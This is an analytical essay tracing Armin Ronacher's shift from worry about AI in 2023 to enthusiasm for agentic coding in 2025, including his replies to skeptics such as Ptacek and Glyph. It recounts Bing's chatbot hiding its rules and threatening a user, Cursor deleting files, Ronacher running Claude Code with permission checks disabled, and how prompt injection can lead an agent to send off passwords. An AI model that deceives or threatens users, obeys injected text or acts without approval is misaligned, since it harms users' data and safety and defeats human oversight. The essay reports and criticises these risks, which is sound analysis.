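# Armin Ronacher's "AI Changes Everything" and the change of view behind it

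## What Ronacher said about AI before June 2025

"AI Changes Everything" is a short essay that the programmer Armin Ronacher published on 4 June 2025. Ronacher wrote that an AI agent now did most of the typing in his programming work, and argued that optimism about AI was the more reasonable stance for everyone. His earlier record only partly supports reading the essay as a skeptic's conversion, though the same blog had carried a worried piece about AI in February 2023.

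*About Me* lists Ronacher's open-source projects, including Flask, a framework for building websites in Python, and Jinja2, a tool that fills page templates with data. Ronacher worked for a decade at Sentry, a company whose software reports crashes and other faults to developers. *Agentic Coding* (Ronacher, 2025), the slides for a talk, gives the role as "first engineer". Much of the work concerned systems that have to stay up. According to *I'm Leaving Sentry* (Ronacher, 2025), the service that takes in customers' data grew from a few thousand requests per second to well over a million. That post, of 31 March 2025, announced Ronacher's departure and a new venture intended to reach people beyond software developers. Ronacher went on to found a company called Earendil.

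### From code suggestion to coding agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text or code in reply to a prompt. Many programmers first used one at work through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant announced on 29 June 2021. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that stores much of the world's open-source code, built it with OpenAI. GitHub's launch text, which the programmer Michael Tsai quoted the same day in *GitHub Copilot* (2021), described "suggestions for whole lines or entire functions" inside the editor. Copilot made these suggestions as the programmer typed, and the programmer could accept or ignore them.

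ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, added conversation. A programmer could paste in an error message, ask what was wrong and get an explanation with corrected code. The programmer still had to copy the correction into the program, run it and come back with the next error. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in LLM, made this quicker by putting the conversation next to the code.

A coding agent is an LLM with tool use, meaning that it can act through other software to run commands, edit files or search the web. An agent told to fix a failing test runs the test, reads the error, edits the file that seems responsible and runs the test again. It may repeat this many times before a human looks at the result. Anthropic's Claude Code, which runs from the command line, works this way. Agentic coding is programming by giving tasks to such an agent and reviewing the results. In the 2025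 slides, Ronacher distinguished "just suggesting code" from taking part in planning, writing and refining it.

The difference matters for everything Ronacher said earlier. A bad answer from Copilot or a chat window has no effect until somebody uses it, but an agent's bad answer may be a command it has already run.

### The Copilot example of July 2021

Within days of Copilot's launch, Ronacher posted an example on Twitter in which the tool reproduced, word for word, a well-known function from the 1999 video game *Quake III Arena*. The function estimates 1/√x, which a 3D game needs constantly, for instance to work out how light falls on a surface. Computing it the ordinary way was slow on the hardware of the time. The function instead treats the 32 bits that store x as a whole number, which is roughly proportional to the logarithm of x. Shifting the bits one place to the right halves that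 logarithm, and subtracting the result from the constant 0x5F3759DF flips its sign and corrects the offset. The resulting bits, read as an ordinary number again, give a first guess y, and one round of a standard correction, y(3/2 − xy²/2), makes the guess accurate enough for a game.

Nobody arrives at that constant by accident, so its appearance in Copilot's output pointed to copying. The game's code is under the GNU General Public License (GPL), a "copyleft" license that requires anyone who distributes a program derived from GPL code to release that program on the same terms. Copilot added the wrong license comment. The programmer Drew DeVault noted in *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering* (2022) that the comment credited someone who had not written the function and suggested much weaker obligations than the GPL imposes.

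DeVault, who disclosed being the founder of a company that competes with GitHub, used the example to set up a half-serious legal puzzle in *Is GitHub a derivative work of GPL'd software?* (2021). Nearly 300 GitHub employees had used Copilot in their daily work during its trial. If a model's output counts as derived from its training data, GitHub's own website might contain copyleft code, and GitHub might have to publish the site's source. A year later, DeVault argued in earnest that if Copilot's output carries no obligations, anyone can strip a free-software license from a function by training a model to repeat it. DeVault asked GitHub to let programmers keep their code out of the model, to track the licenses of the training code, and to remove copyleft code unless GitHub was willing to release the model itself as free software.

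Others thought the legal risk was small. *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright?*, a post on the technology-law blog TechnoLlama, doubted that Copilot would "recreate large chunks of code from only one source". Julia Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who works on copyright, argued in a piece excerpted in Tsai's *GitHub Copilot and Copyright* that the short snippets Copilot repeats would rarely be original enough for protection. Reda also found it astonishing that free-software advocates, of all people, were calling for copyright to reach as far as possible.

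Ronacher's example counts somewhat against both replies, since it is a complete and very peculiar function from an identifiable source. But it is little evidence of how often such copying happens. DeVault acknowledged that the prompt was "deliberately provoked", because it began with the first characters of the function's name. The function is also famous and widely copied, which makes it about the easiest case one could pick. DeVault thought an unlucky programmer could trigger something similar without trying, but gave no example.

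The tweet showed Copilot doing something its makers did not want, but DeVault made the broader case against the product. The example does not make Ronacher an opponent of Copilot. Ronacher later used the tool, licenses personal open-source work so that others can do what they like with it, and by 2025 held that copyright terms were too long.

### The Bing essay of February 2023

Ronacher expressed worry about AI in *I Think AI Would Kill my Wife* (Ronacher, 2023), dated 17 February. Microsoft had just added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its search engine Bing, and users were publishing bizarre conversations with it. In some of them, the chatbot insisted that the user was wrong about the year. Ronacher suggested that the trouble started when the search results the chatbot fed into its own input did not match what the model had learned in training.

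The essay begins with a joke Ronacher had made some time before about giving ChatGPT a remote command line and a monitoring service and letting it run a company's servers. Ronacher argued that operating a live service takes a lot of context that the model does not have, "so it can only fail". It might correctly identify that a database was running out of disk space, then solve the problem by deleting data at random. Ronacher thought it was obvious that nobody should let ChatGPT operate live systems or give it a shell, the program through which a user types commands to a computer.

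The essay then describes what Bing's chatbot was already doing with text alone. Users had extracted what looked like its hidden instructions, which required it to keep its internal alias, Sydney, secret and to refuse to disclose or change its rules. Ronacher did not know whether the leaked wording was genuine but thought it hardly mattered, because the chatbot clearly behaved as if it had something to hide. When asked about an article by the programmer Simon Willison that discussed the rules, it said Willison had made up the conversation. In a reply to Marvin von Hagen, who had published the rules, it called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety" and added, "My rules are more important than not harming you."

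Ronacher considered the chatbot "not sentient, at least by our definition of it", but it had learned from a vast amount of human writing and so behaved as though it had emotions. In a conversation that the *New York Times* published, it declared its love for the reporter. When the reporter tried to change the subject to movies, it favored romantic ones and rejected science fiction because such films "are not about us". An LLM composes each reply from the conversation so far, so one overwrought passage makes the next more likely. Ronacher thought it crucial that the apparent mood kept shaping the output long after the topic that set it off had passed.

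Ronacher then described a thought experiment. A person is strapped to a chair in front of a gun, and a single web request will start a small motor that pulls the trigger. The chatbot can send that request, and its input includes the information that the person in the chair is the user's partner and that the request would be fatal. Ronacher bet that the chances of the chatbot firing the gun at some point in an ordinary conversation were "not that small".

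This is a guess, and Ronacher presented it as one. No one had run anything like the test, and the essay offers no figure. Its evidence is a handful of transcripts that people shared because they were so strange, so they are a poor guide to how often chatbots misbehave. Writing a threat is much closer to carrying it out for an LLM with tool use than for a person, because the LLM makes web requests by producing text, and whatever tilts its words toward jealousy can tilt its requests too. The argument also holds if failures are much rarer than Ronacher guessed, because even a rare failure is too many when the action cannot be undone.

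Ronacher admitted that the gun example was contrived and expected real trouble to come in more ordinary ways. Most complex online services require a login, which would slow things down, but people were already connecting chatbots to their home automation. He saw the underlying problem as a lack of control, since developers could not even stop a chatbot from revealing its instructions, let alone guarantee that it would do no harm. He suggested only that people take more care about which tools they give chatbots. The final paragraph differs in tone from the title, opening with "I don't think the world will end, I think it will be quite exciting".

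### What kind of skepticism

A month later Ronacher wrote about AI again in *Lessons from a Pessimist* (20 March 2023), a post mainly about temperament that used AI as its example. Ronacher claimed to be a "functional and pragmatic pessimist", someone who expects difficulties, plans around them and still wants the thing to work. Destructive pessimists expect or even want failure. Ronacher called the common objections to AI, including copyright, moral concerns and doubts about what the systems could do, "absolutely worth considering", and cited the Bing essay as a similar contribution. But Ronacher also argued that AI would keep advancing, that being afraid of it was "simply unproductive", and that the sensible course was to assume that things could go wrong, act accordingly and give the technology "a fair chance".

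Ronacher's February essay was not a case for staying away from AI, and he said so within five weeks. It raises two separate doubts, which are easy to confuse because both lead to the advice not to give an LLM a shell. The doubt about competence is that the model lacks the context to run a server and will make a mess of it. Better models and tools could resolve this, and anyone could check by watching them work. The doubt about control is that nobody can be sure what a system trained on human behavior will do once its output has effects in the world. Greater competence does not resolve this and may raise the stakes, because people will trust a capable agent with more. A programmer who later finds that an agent handles the command line well has good reason to drop the first doubt, but would need a different kind of evidence to drop the second.

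### Ronacher's use of AI before Claude Code

After March 2023, there is little public record of Ronacher's views on AI. On the blog's index page *Entries tagged "thoughts"*, no title mentions AI between the Bing essay and "AI Changes Everything". The index is incomplete, and a post can discuss AI without naming it in the title, but there is no series of essays that shows his opinion shifting.

Ronacher was using AI tools in the meantime. In *GenAI Criticism and Moral Quandaries*, written six days after "AI Changes Everything", Ronacher (2025) reports using LLMs "extensively for learning" since the early days of ChatGPT, because learning from books had never come easily. For programming, Ronacher used Copilot first, then Cursor, then Claude Code. Ronacher also recalled that Sentry's employees took up AI tools before the company paid for any, and that management realized how many were using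 them only when AI invoices piled up among staff expenses. Ronacher wrote these recollections at a moment of high enthusiasm, and the Bing essay describes the early days slightly differently. In that essay, Ronacher called the experience with ChatGPT "mostly amusing", a matter of getting it to talk in silly voices. Both accounts can be true if the serious use began a little later. Ronacher also concedes in the 2025 post that seeing so much potential in AI "hasn't always been my stance".

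Firmer evidence comes from January 2025, when Ronacher (2025) complained in *Build It Yourself* about programmers who use other people's packages for trivial jobs. One package that only reports the size of a terminal window had gone through 26 releases, although the underlying mechanism has barely changed in decades. Writing such functions oneself used to take time, but Ronacher argued that having ChatGPT or Cursor write one was now faster than starting to look for a package. The claim covers only functions a few lines long that need almost no upkeep.

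Six days later, in January 2025, Ronacher published a much broader account, *How I Use AI: Meet My Promptly Hired Model Intern*. The post describes Ronacher as "mostly an enthusiastic user" rather than an expert. It calls AI "indispensable" for both programming and writing, and reports a significant gain in productivity, though nowhere near the week's work in a day that another developer had claimed. Ronacher found the models excellent at Python, passable at JavaScript and "horrible" at Rust, a language Ronacher uses a good deal. The workaround was to solve a hard problem in Python first and then ask for a translation. Because the models made errors, Ronacher checked their output selectively, as one would a colleague's advice, and took responsibility for the result. Ronacher had no patience for slop, meaning AI output passed on without care or checking, and thought much less of anyone who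 sent an obviously machine-written code contribution without disclosing it.

Ronacher applied the same rule to the blog. *AI Transparency Statement*, an undated note, says that LLMs help with grammar, style and brainstorming while the substance is Ronacher's own. The January post already described that routine, including having a model "roast" a draft in the style of an internet forum.

In January, Ronacher said AI was changing so quickly that people who had tried it two years earlier and given up were in a worse position to assess it than people who had never tried it. Ronacher had kept using it since the time of the Bing essay, two years earlier, and four months before "AI Changes Everything" already claimed to be an enthusiast. But the programming help described in January consisted of explanations, prototypes and pieces of code for Ronacher to check and use. Ronacher did not yet routinely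 let a model run commands and complete a task on its own.

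## What the essay says and how Ronacher was working

By the time of the essay, Ronacher was letting a model run commands and finish tasks alone. Ronacher (2025), in *AI Changes Everything*, reports that work on a new project had moved within two months from Cursor to Claude Code, "almost entirely hands-off". Ronacher would give the agent instructions, read a book while it worked, and then review the changes. The agent also kept working while Ronacher made coffee or was at the playground, and it was reorganizing some code while Ronacher wrote the essay. In January, Ronacher had also called the model an intern, but one that supplied pieces for Ronacher to use. Now Ronacher preferred being "an engineering lead to a virtual programmer intern" over typing the code, which would have been hard to believe six months earlier.

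Ronacher later explained what had prompted the change of view in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Python, Go, Rust, TypeScript and AI with Armin Ronacher*, a podcast episode of 8 October 2025. The agent had started doing work that Ronacher hated but knew was necessary. For example, one part of a live service was failing because of several separate mistakes, including wrong permissions at the hosting provider, and each mistake hid the next. Ronacher expected to spend at least two hours on the problem, but instead pasted in some logs and did something else while Claude worked through the mistakes. Another hated chore was writing a small program that reliably triggers a bug so that it can be studied. Before April or May, Cursor's own agent mode had not managed this kind of work for Ronacher.

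### The 30% figure

The essay gives only one figure for the benefit. Ronacher wrote that he was "not really" programming faster, "but it feels like I've gained 30% more time in my day".

In an eight-hour day, 30% is about 2.4 hours. If the same work takes only 5.6 hours of Ronacher's attention, each hour of attention produces about 1.4 times as much as before (8 ÷ 5.6). The project moves no faster, but Ronacher can do other things in the freed time. Short stretches between an instruction and a review are good for reading a few pages, but they are less useful than a continuous block of free time.

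Ronacher did not time any of this. The essay has no count of finished tasks, no comparison with a similar project done by hand, and no allowance for problems later caused by faults that a review missed. "Feels like" is the accurate wording, and programmers can badly misjudge their own speed.

The figure also leaves out work that would never have happened without the agent. On the podcast, Ronacher recalled a team at Sentry spending about three weeks on a basic tool for seeing whether a new way of grouping similar errors beat the old one. He was sure that Claude could now produce a better-looking version, about 5,000 lines of code, in half an hour. That would be an enormous speed-up, but it is compatible with "not really" programming faster, because nobody has to maintain a throwaway internal tool or review it very carefully. Ronacher also made this estimate already knowing what the tool had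 to do.

The essay's picture of coffee and the playground may be accurate for the daytime, but Ronacher was also losing sleep to Claude Code in the same weeks. "I currently don't sleep a lot", Ronacher wrote on a slide for a talk at the end of June, and called Claude Code "catnip for programmers". According to *Talk*, a blogger's chapter notes, Ronacher recorded the talk at midnight. On the podcast, Ronacher described working through whole nights for one more prompt and feeling that any minute without the agent running was wasted. Ronacher compared it to a slot machine and said it took a while to get out of this way of thinking.

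### From the project to the wider world

After the opening, Ronacher turns to what AI means for everyone else. Ronacher first claims that the change is irreversible, because existing systems would still alter how people work and learn even if all training stopped that day. An engineer "coming from a world of deterministic things" expects a program to do the same thing each time it gets the same input, but an agent may take a different route on every attempt, and sometimes a bad one. Ronacher says only that this messiness "took a while to digest". The essay offers no method for containing it, though Ronacher's later posts do.

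The essay then turns to the spread of ChatGPT. Baristas, hairdressers and parents at the playground had told Ronacher about using it for letters, recipes, translations and their children's homework. Smartphones had caught on more slowly, and most of the world had yet to try AI. These conversations are decent evidence that people outside technology found AI worth using, but they provide little evidence about whether the homework help did the children any good.

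Ronacher then wonders why so many technologists were holding out, including engineers and open-source contributors he had respected for years, and says that Thomas Ptacek's essay mocking AI skeptics "really resonated". He asks of the technologists' resistance, "What is that?", but doesn't try to answer. His earlier blog post *Lessons from a Pessimist* had already given some answers, listing copyright, moral concerns and doubts about capability as objections to AI that deserved consideration.

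The essay's most serious worry is about children, and Ronacher leaves it unresolved. He asks what becomes of schools if AI can teach better than a classroom of thirty, and how children who grow up with it will learn to reason without becoming dependent on it. Much depends on whether AI does teach better, and the essay gives no evidence that it does.

On world politics, Ronacher compares AI to the steam engine. Other countries had been content to use search engines and social media from the United States, but no country could do without steam power, and many manufacturers soon competed to supply it. Ronacher expects every nation and corporation to want its own models in the same way. This could be a worry about rivalry or a hope that no single supplier will dominate, and Ronacher doesn't say which. Ronacher's own daily work had come to depend on one American company's agent.

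Ronacher gives a definite answer only to the worry about jobs, saying that the work of programmers and artists will change but "won't vanish". The evidence is personal: Ronacher's skills as a programmer felt more relevant than ever, and the flood of AI-generated art had made Ronacher more determined to hire an excellent designer. The blogger at Engineer in Tokyo agreed in *TIL* (2025), a weekly reading list, that the change was probably irreversible, but did not share the view that AI "won't replace people". Ronacher's two examples, a very experienced programmer and an excellent designer, are both people at the top of their trades. If AI does "raise the bar for everybody all at once", as Ronacher suggests, people who were only slightly above the old bar have the most to fear.

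The essay ends by comparing AI to electricity and the printing press and asking readers to meet it with "curiosity, responsibility and the conviction that this future will be bright". It does not explain what responsibility would require. It also leaves out energy use and copyright, which Ronacher took up in a second post six days later, after readers objected that the essay brushed criticism aside. Neither post mentions security, which is strange because Ronacher was running the agent with no restrictions.

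### The working method

On 12 June, Ronacher described the working practice behind the essay. Ronacher paid $100 a month for the cheaper of Anthropic's two flat-rate "Max" subscriptions and used only Sonnet, the less expensive model, preferring its output to that of the larger Opus. Ronacher typically assigned the agent a task, waited for it to finish, and reviewed the result, rarely interrupting it and using a code editor mostly for final touches.

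Most of the advice concerns the agent's environment. An agent works by trying something, reading the result and trying again, so a slow or misleading result hinders it more than it would hinder a person who can guess what went wrong. For example, if an agent tries to run a Rust test that doesn't exist, the test runner executes no tests and reports no error, so the agent may treat its fix as successful.

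Ronacher therefore recommended Go, a plain language from Google, for new server software. Go makes most things explicit, its tests are easy to run, and its libraries change little, so what a model learned in training stays correct for longer. Python, the language of Flask, does more implicitly and starts slowly, which causes growing delays when an agent launches it repeatedly. In a rough test Ronacher described to The Pragmatic Engineer, the agent wrote the same type of program ten times in each of several languages and succeeded far more often in Go than in Python or Rust. Ronacher gave no counts, and ten attempts can only show large differences.

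The advice on languages is now dated. In August 2026, Ronacher wrote in *Fast and Hard Code* that LLMs had made the choice of language "much less consequential than it used to be", and that people who might never have chosen Rust before were now shipping it.

The advice on logs depends less on any one language. A web application normally splits its log messages among the server, the browser and the database. Ronacher sent them all to a single file and gave the agent a short command for reading the latest lines. The command leaves out older lines because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and old errors and abandoned attempts in that text can lead it to repeat them. Simon Willison's *Agentic Coding Recommendations* (2025), a note on the post of 12 June, highlights one use of this log. Ronacher's application emails a link to each new user. In testing, it also writes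 the email to the log, so the agent can find the link, open it in a browser it controls and complete the registration without help.

Willison also points to a half-hour video in which Ronacher and Claude Code resolve two "medium complexity" issues in one of his template libraries. The library is written in Rust, so the video shows the agent doing useful work outside its best language. It is firmer evidence than the 30% because anyone can watch it. Still, Ronacher had written the library and picked the issues, and he could quickly tell whether a fix was good.

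By the end of June, Ronacher was using Claude Code for much more than programming. It configured the computer, browsed the web and made the slides for the talk. It also helped sell things on willhaben, an Austrian classified-ads site, through a browser that was already signed in. Ronacher supplied the photographs, and the agent looked up a price and wrote the description.

### Full permissions

Claude Code normally asks for approval before it takes actions that could do damage. Ronacher turned all of these checks off, using an option that Anthropic named "dangerously-skip-permissions" and that users call "yolo mode". An agent that stops every minute or two to ask whether it may run a command needs someone at the keyboard to answer, so the free time described in the essay depends on full permissions as well as a capable model. Ronacher said in the talk that the setting led to a huge increase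 in productivity. Willison, who follows these tools closely, wrote on 29 June that he had not yet been "brave enough" to use it. He planned to start inside a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer.

Willison warns in *Designing agentic loops* that agents "can make poor decisions" or fall for prompt injection. A poor decision might be running a command that deletes the wrong folder. In a prompt injection, an attacker might hide a sentence in a web page or a bug report telling the agent to send off the user's passwords. The agent may obey, because an LLM receives the user's instructions and the material it is working on as one body of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Willison's rule of thumb is that the danger becomes acute when an agent has access to private data, reads material from strangers and can send information out. Ronacher's agent met all three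 conditions, since it read the open web, had a signed-in browser and could run any command.

A container helps with the first risk more than the second. It protects the files outside it, but a password the agent needs has to be inside, and an agent with internet access can still send it somewhere. On 12 June, Ronacher recommended a container to anyone concerned about the risk and conceded that some would call the setting irresponsible. He added that it worked surprisingly well without one "if you can watch it do its thing a bit". It is hard to watch an agent while at the playground.

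According to a viewer's summary of the talk, made with Google's NotebookLM, Ronacher called prompt injection an unsolved problem but considered the risk acceptable for typical projects because it had caused no significant trouble so far. Ronacher also reportedly trusted Claude Code more than Cursor, which had occasionally deleted files it should have left alone.

That experience is some evidence about the risk of accidents, but weaker evidence than it seems. If each task had a 1% chance of ending in disaster, an agent would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without one (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A few weeks without an attack are even weaker evidence about the risk of attacks, because attackers go where there is something to gain, and few people worked this way in June 2025.

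The risk may still have been worth taking for Ronacher. The company was new and the code was under version control, which stores every earlier version of a program and makes most mistakes easy to undo. A programmer with customers' records on the same machine would be taking the same risk with other people's data.

### Compared with 2023

Ronacher presents the essay as the end of a long journey. "Just two years ago I was convinced AI might kill my wife," Ronacher writes, but this overstates the 2023 claim. Ronacher had then offered a bet about one erratic chatbot in a deliberately contrived setup, and had put the chances at "not that small". Ronacher also told The Pragmatic Engineer podcast that the blog had been "incredibly negative" about AI for programming until February or March 2025, though it had called AI indispensable that January. Both recollections make the earlier attitude seem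 darker, and the change larger, than the posts written at the time do.

Ronacher probably had something narrower in mind. The essay also says that it took a while "to even warm up to tool usage by AI", and on that question Ronacher did reverse position. In the Bing essay, Ronacher had warned against giving ChatGPT a shell and had worried about letting a chatbot make web requests. Two years later, Ronacher's agent could use a shell and make web requests without anyone's approval. By October 2025, the old joke about letting ChatGPT run a company's servers had partly come true. Claude had built Ronacher a control system for viewing logs from the live service and was helping to diagnose the service's faults, though Ronacher still copied some of those logs over by hand.

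Ronacher explains the reversal by saying that "we've come incredibly far". This is a fair answer to the 2023 doubt about competence, and months of daily use support it. It does not answer the doubt about control, because the essay does not mention whether newer models are steadier than Bing's chatbot was. Prompt injection is also a control problem, and if the summary of the talk is right, Ronacher knew that it had no solution.

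Ronacher could have made a better defense by noting that most of what a coding agent does to a program under version control can be undone in seconds, whereas the 2023 thought experiment depended on an action that nobody could reverse. A developer could reasonably let an agent edit code freely and still make it ask before it sends a message, spends money or touches a live system. Full permissions remove that distinction, and Ronacher offered no argument for removing it except his report that things had gone well.

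### Optimism "for everyone"

Toward the end of the essay, Ronacher grants having "good personal reasons to be optimistic", but adds that more time with the tools had strengthened the belief that optimism was "the more reasonable stance for everyone". Ronacher supports this with a short list of things AI can do: increase human agency "when used well", help people communicate across cultures, open up access to knowledge, and speed up medicine, science and engineering.

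Ronacher's experience with Claude Code is good evidence of what the tool can do. He is a demanding engineer, and he reports that the agent finishes real tasks and has published a recording of it doing so. This makes it hard to maintain that such tools are useless, so the essay's case is strong against the holdouts who were, in his words, "denying its capabilities". But an agent's ability to refactor code well is little evidence about whether AI will be good for people in general.

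Ronacher was also unusually well placed to benefit. As a founder with about twenty years of programming experience and an empty project, Ronacher could pick a language to suit the agent and arrange everything else around it. Programming is also a favorable case because tests catch many of the agent's errors within seconds. A parent checking an AI's explanation of a homework problem has no comparable quick check. Ronacher could also use the 2.4 hours freely, including on a book. An employee whose work takes 30% less attention may get more work, or the employer may decide that it needs fewer people.

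Part of the essay's optimism concerns agency, meaning people's ability to do things they could not do before, and by October Ronacher had better evidence for it. He gave The Pragmatic Engineer two examples. His co-founder, who is not a programmer, was using agents to build working prototypes of product features in a codebase that Ronacher mostly did not look at. Ronacher had also talked for four hours on a train with an air traffic controller who had begun writing small programs with ChatGPT to solve immediate problems. Both had gained an ability that used to take months to learn. But the co-founder's code only had to show whether an idea was worth pursuing, and Ronacher could replace it if it was.

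The claim that AI is irreversible does not justify Ronacher's optimism either. If no country could refuse the steam engine, that is a reason to learn about steam engines, but it does not show who will be better off for having them. Similarly, Ronacher's experience is a good reason for a skeptical programmer to spend a few weeks with an agent, and that is enough to support his call for curiosity. His conviction that the future will be bright also depends on AI being "used well", and he does not say who would ensure that.

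## The argument with AI skeptics in June 2025

Ronacher drew on an essay from two days earlier when he complained about technologists who reject AI. In *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, Thomas Ptacek (2025), who has shipped software since the mid-1990s, argued that some of the smartest programmers he knew were dismissing LLMs for unserious reasons. He confined the argument to programming and was inclined to believe the skeptics about art, music and writing. Willison (2025) linked to the essay on 2 June and thought its frustrated tone captured how it feels to keep telling other programmers that LLMs are useful.

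### Ptacek's case and a rebuttal

Ptacek thought that many skeptics had never tried an agent, and had only pasted code from a ChatGPT page into an editor and found it broken. If an agent's LLM invents a function that doesn't exist, the compiler rejects the code and the agent tries again, so Ptacek considered hallucination more or less solved for programming. That is true only of mistakes a compiler or a test can detect. A program can compile, pass its tests and still charge the customer twice. To catch mistakes like that, Ptacek relied on a person reading the code line by line. Almost none of the code his preferred model wrote went into a project without edits.

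Otherwise, he worried little about quality. He thought that much code only has to be adequate, and that LLMs raised the minimum standard even if they lowered the maximum. He compared programmers who objected in the name of craft to woodworkers who insist on building the office table by hand when they could buy one.

Ronacher endorsed this essay but was more optimistic than its author and took more risks. Ptacek wrote that "LLMs really might displace many software developers" and had no idea whether people would be better off, while Ronacher said programming jobs would not vanish. Ian Lewis, who writes the blog Engineer in Tokyo, was closer to Ptacek. He expected that the job would need completely different skills and that many programmers who disliked the new work would leave. Ptacek did not give LLMs access to live systems and described agents working inside a virtual machine, which keeps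 them apart from the rest of the computer, while Ronacher was running an agent with full permissions.

Ludicity's *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* was the rudest reply and one of the better ones. It criticized Ptacek's remark that anyone who had failed with LLMs six months earlier was not doing what serious users now did. The blogger, who runs a consultancy, granted that the tools might have improved that fast, but pointed out that enthusiasts had sounded just as certain six months before. If the skeptics were right then, the enthusiasts were wrong, and readers have some reason to discount what enthusiasts say now.

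Ptacek's most dramatic evidence came from an unnamed friend who felt he was "sipping rocket fuel" while colleagues without AI stood still, and who, Ptacek said, had no reason to lie. The blogger answered that people can be sincerely wrong about their own productivity, and quoted acquaintances with more mixed results. One had an LLM fix the biggest performance problem in an application but also make an "insane decision" about error handling. Another watched an agent spend five hours failing to repair some tests. After looking at several videos of AI programming, the blogger thought the tools would help with a fair number of tedious problems but did not seem to make programming dramatically faster.

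Ptacek told programmers to drop the subject of copyright, because "No profession has demonstrated more contempt for intellectual property." The blogger replied that some programmers' bad-faith arguments for piracy do not entitle large companies to take other people's work. The blogger was right, because Ptacek had shown at most that some of the people complaining were hypocrites.

### Glyph's objections and Ronacher's answers

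Ronacher responded to the complaint that "AI Changes Everything" brushed criticism aside with a reply on 10 June to Glyph, a programmer he respected. In *I Think I’m Done Thinking About genAI For Now*, Glyph had set out a long list of objections, saying he wanted to be able to stop thinking about them. He called his own analysis "hopelessly negatively biased", admitted to "woefully little experience" with the tools, and conceded that he could not prove his case. Like Ptacek, Ronacher limited his reply to code and simple text, where people want something that works and do not care whether it is art.

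**Quality.** Almost every time Glyph had tried AI tools, the result was a disaster. He believed that agents make their mistakes where a reviewer is least likely to notice, and he complained that enthusiasts excused every failure by saying he should have used the paid model, or Claude, or an agent. Ronacher, who called his own results "astonishingly positive", attributed the difference to practice. On its own, this is another excuse of the same kind, since any critic can be told to practice more. But Glyph had also asked exactly what configuration would count as a fair test, and Ronacher nearly provided one in his post of 12 June, where he named a model, recommended a language and described a way of handling logs. Glyph had ruled out most ways of trying it. He did not want to use cloud models because of their energy demands, would not put AI code into other people's projects because of the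 legal risk, and had no time for a new project.

**Adoption.** Glyph suspected that executives were mandating AI because most people wouldn't bother with it otherwise. In this reply, Ronacher recalled the early uptake among Sentry's staff, which is a direct counterexample. He added that some friends outside the industry paid for AI themselves and hid their use from employers who tried to prevent it. He also claimed that quiet adoption is probably more common than mandates, but this is a guess. Mandates did exist, and he acknowledged Shopify's. Executives had also told the Ludicity blogger that they could not get projects funded without pretending that AI was involved.

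**Code review.** Glyph loves reviewing code because both he and the other programmer learn from it, whereas an LLM repeats a mistake as soon as the correction drops out of the text it can take in. He said he still would not want an LLM that had consensual training data, used modest energy and made him more efficient. He had found the history of one project built with an LLM "nauseating" to read. Ronacher answered that he reviews code to get it merged and mostly helps colleagues grow in one-on-one conversations. He found correcting an agent "quite freeing" because he could nitpick without worrying about burdening anyone, though he acknowledged that the novelty had not worn off. The two enjoy different kinds of review, and a programmer whose employer adopts agents may not get to choose between them.

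Enjoyment also affects safety, because bored reviewers miss things. Lewis described a video in which the programmer Steve Yegge said he was reading all of Claude's code, then almost immediately approved a command while saying he didn't know what it meant. Glyph (2026) later argued in *What Is Code Review For?* that review is not for catching bugs at all. For LLM-written code, Glyph recommended automated checks that make the agent fail at once when it repeats an error. Ronacher gives similar advice about an agent's environment, but if Glyph is right, Ronacher's habit of reviewing the changes afterwards protects him less than the June essay suggests.

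Ronacher did not respond to one of Glyph's more interesting arguments about programming, which is that the unpleasantness of writing the same code over and over pushes a team to fix the design that makes the repetition necessary. An LLM removes the unpleasantness but leaves the design as it was, with more code now depending on it. Ronacher also did not address privacy, including Glyph's example of women telling YouTube viewers to upload records of their menstrual cycles to ChatGPT.

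**Energy.** A year earlier, Glyph had thought concern about AI's energy use was overblown, but he had since changed his mind. Ronacher replied that electric cars will require more power anyway, that the climate problem is "give or take" the same with or without AI, and that the extra demand "might actually do us a great service here" because solar is the cheapest source to build. Solar being the cheapest source does not show that extra demand would help the climate. Suppose AI adds 100 units of demand and new solar plants supply 80 of them. Emissions still rise if fossil fuels supply the other 20, and if solar supplies all 100, emissions stay the same. To reduce emissions, the extra demand would have to make solar cheap enough to displace fossil plants already serving other customers. That is possible, since larger production can lower prices, but Ronacher did not make that argument or give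 any figures.

Glyph also predicted that investors would not recover their money and that the resulting crash would bring mass layoffs. Ronacher answered that margins would shrink, competition would be strong and somebody would make money. This described the market for AI but did not address Glyph's worry about the people who would lose their jobs.

**Copyright and scraping.** The two men agree more about copyright than the word "stealing" suggests. Ronacher thinks copyright terms are too long and that scraping, the automated copying of websites, is beneficial. Glyph conceded that intellectual property had been "a pretty bad idea from the beginning". He objected that billionaires get to break the rules while ordinary people cannot afford the lawyers, and that scrapers ignore website owners' wishes and overload their servers. Ronacher suspected that there were more scrapers than before, not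 more aggressive ones, though the problem is the same for the owner of an overloaded site. He said "we might just have to accept it for a little while".

Ronacher's reply also does not address the problem in his own 2021 tweet about Copilot, a wrong license comment on copied code. That problem matters to anyone who puts the code into a product, however long copyright ought to last. Glyph raised this practical concern in 2025 when he declined to bring "existential legal risk" into other people's infrastructure. He had searched for copied snippets in the project whose history he disliked and found none, so the 2021 example may be weak evidence about newer tools. Ronacher could have argued that, but he defended a general view of copyright, which does not help a maintainer decide whether to accept a contribution.

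**Cheating and learning.** Glyph called AI "a forklift at the gym" because it lifts the weight and the student gets no stronger. Ronacher, by contrast, had used an LLM to explain hash tables, a way of storing data for fast lookup, to his son, and had adapted a prompt for Socratic teaching to help him understand entropy. This is good evidence that AI can help someone who wants to learn and has an interested parent nearby.

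Ronacher argued that when students cheat, "it wasn’t about learning in the first case" but about passing a test. But many assignments serve both purposes. A reluctant student who writes a poor essay the night before still has to read something and put an argument together. If a tool can finish the essay in a minute, the student loses that practice, even though the motive hasn't changed. The historian Benjamin Breen, whom Willison (2025) quoted that June, feared that students would have "never experienced the feeling of focused intellectual work" once effort became optional. Ronacher admitted that his teaching examples did not do much about cheating, and said that education needed reform in any case.

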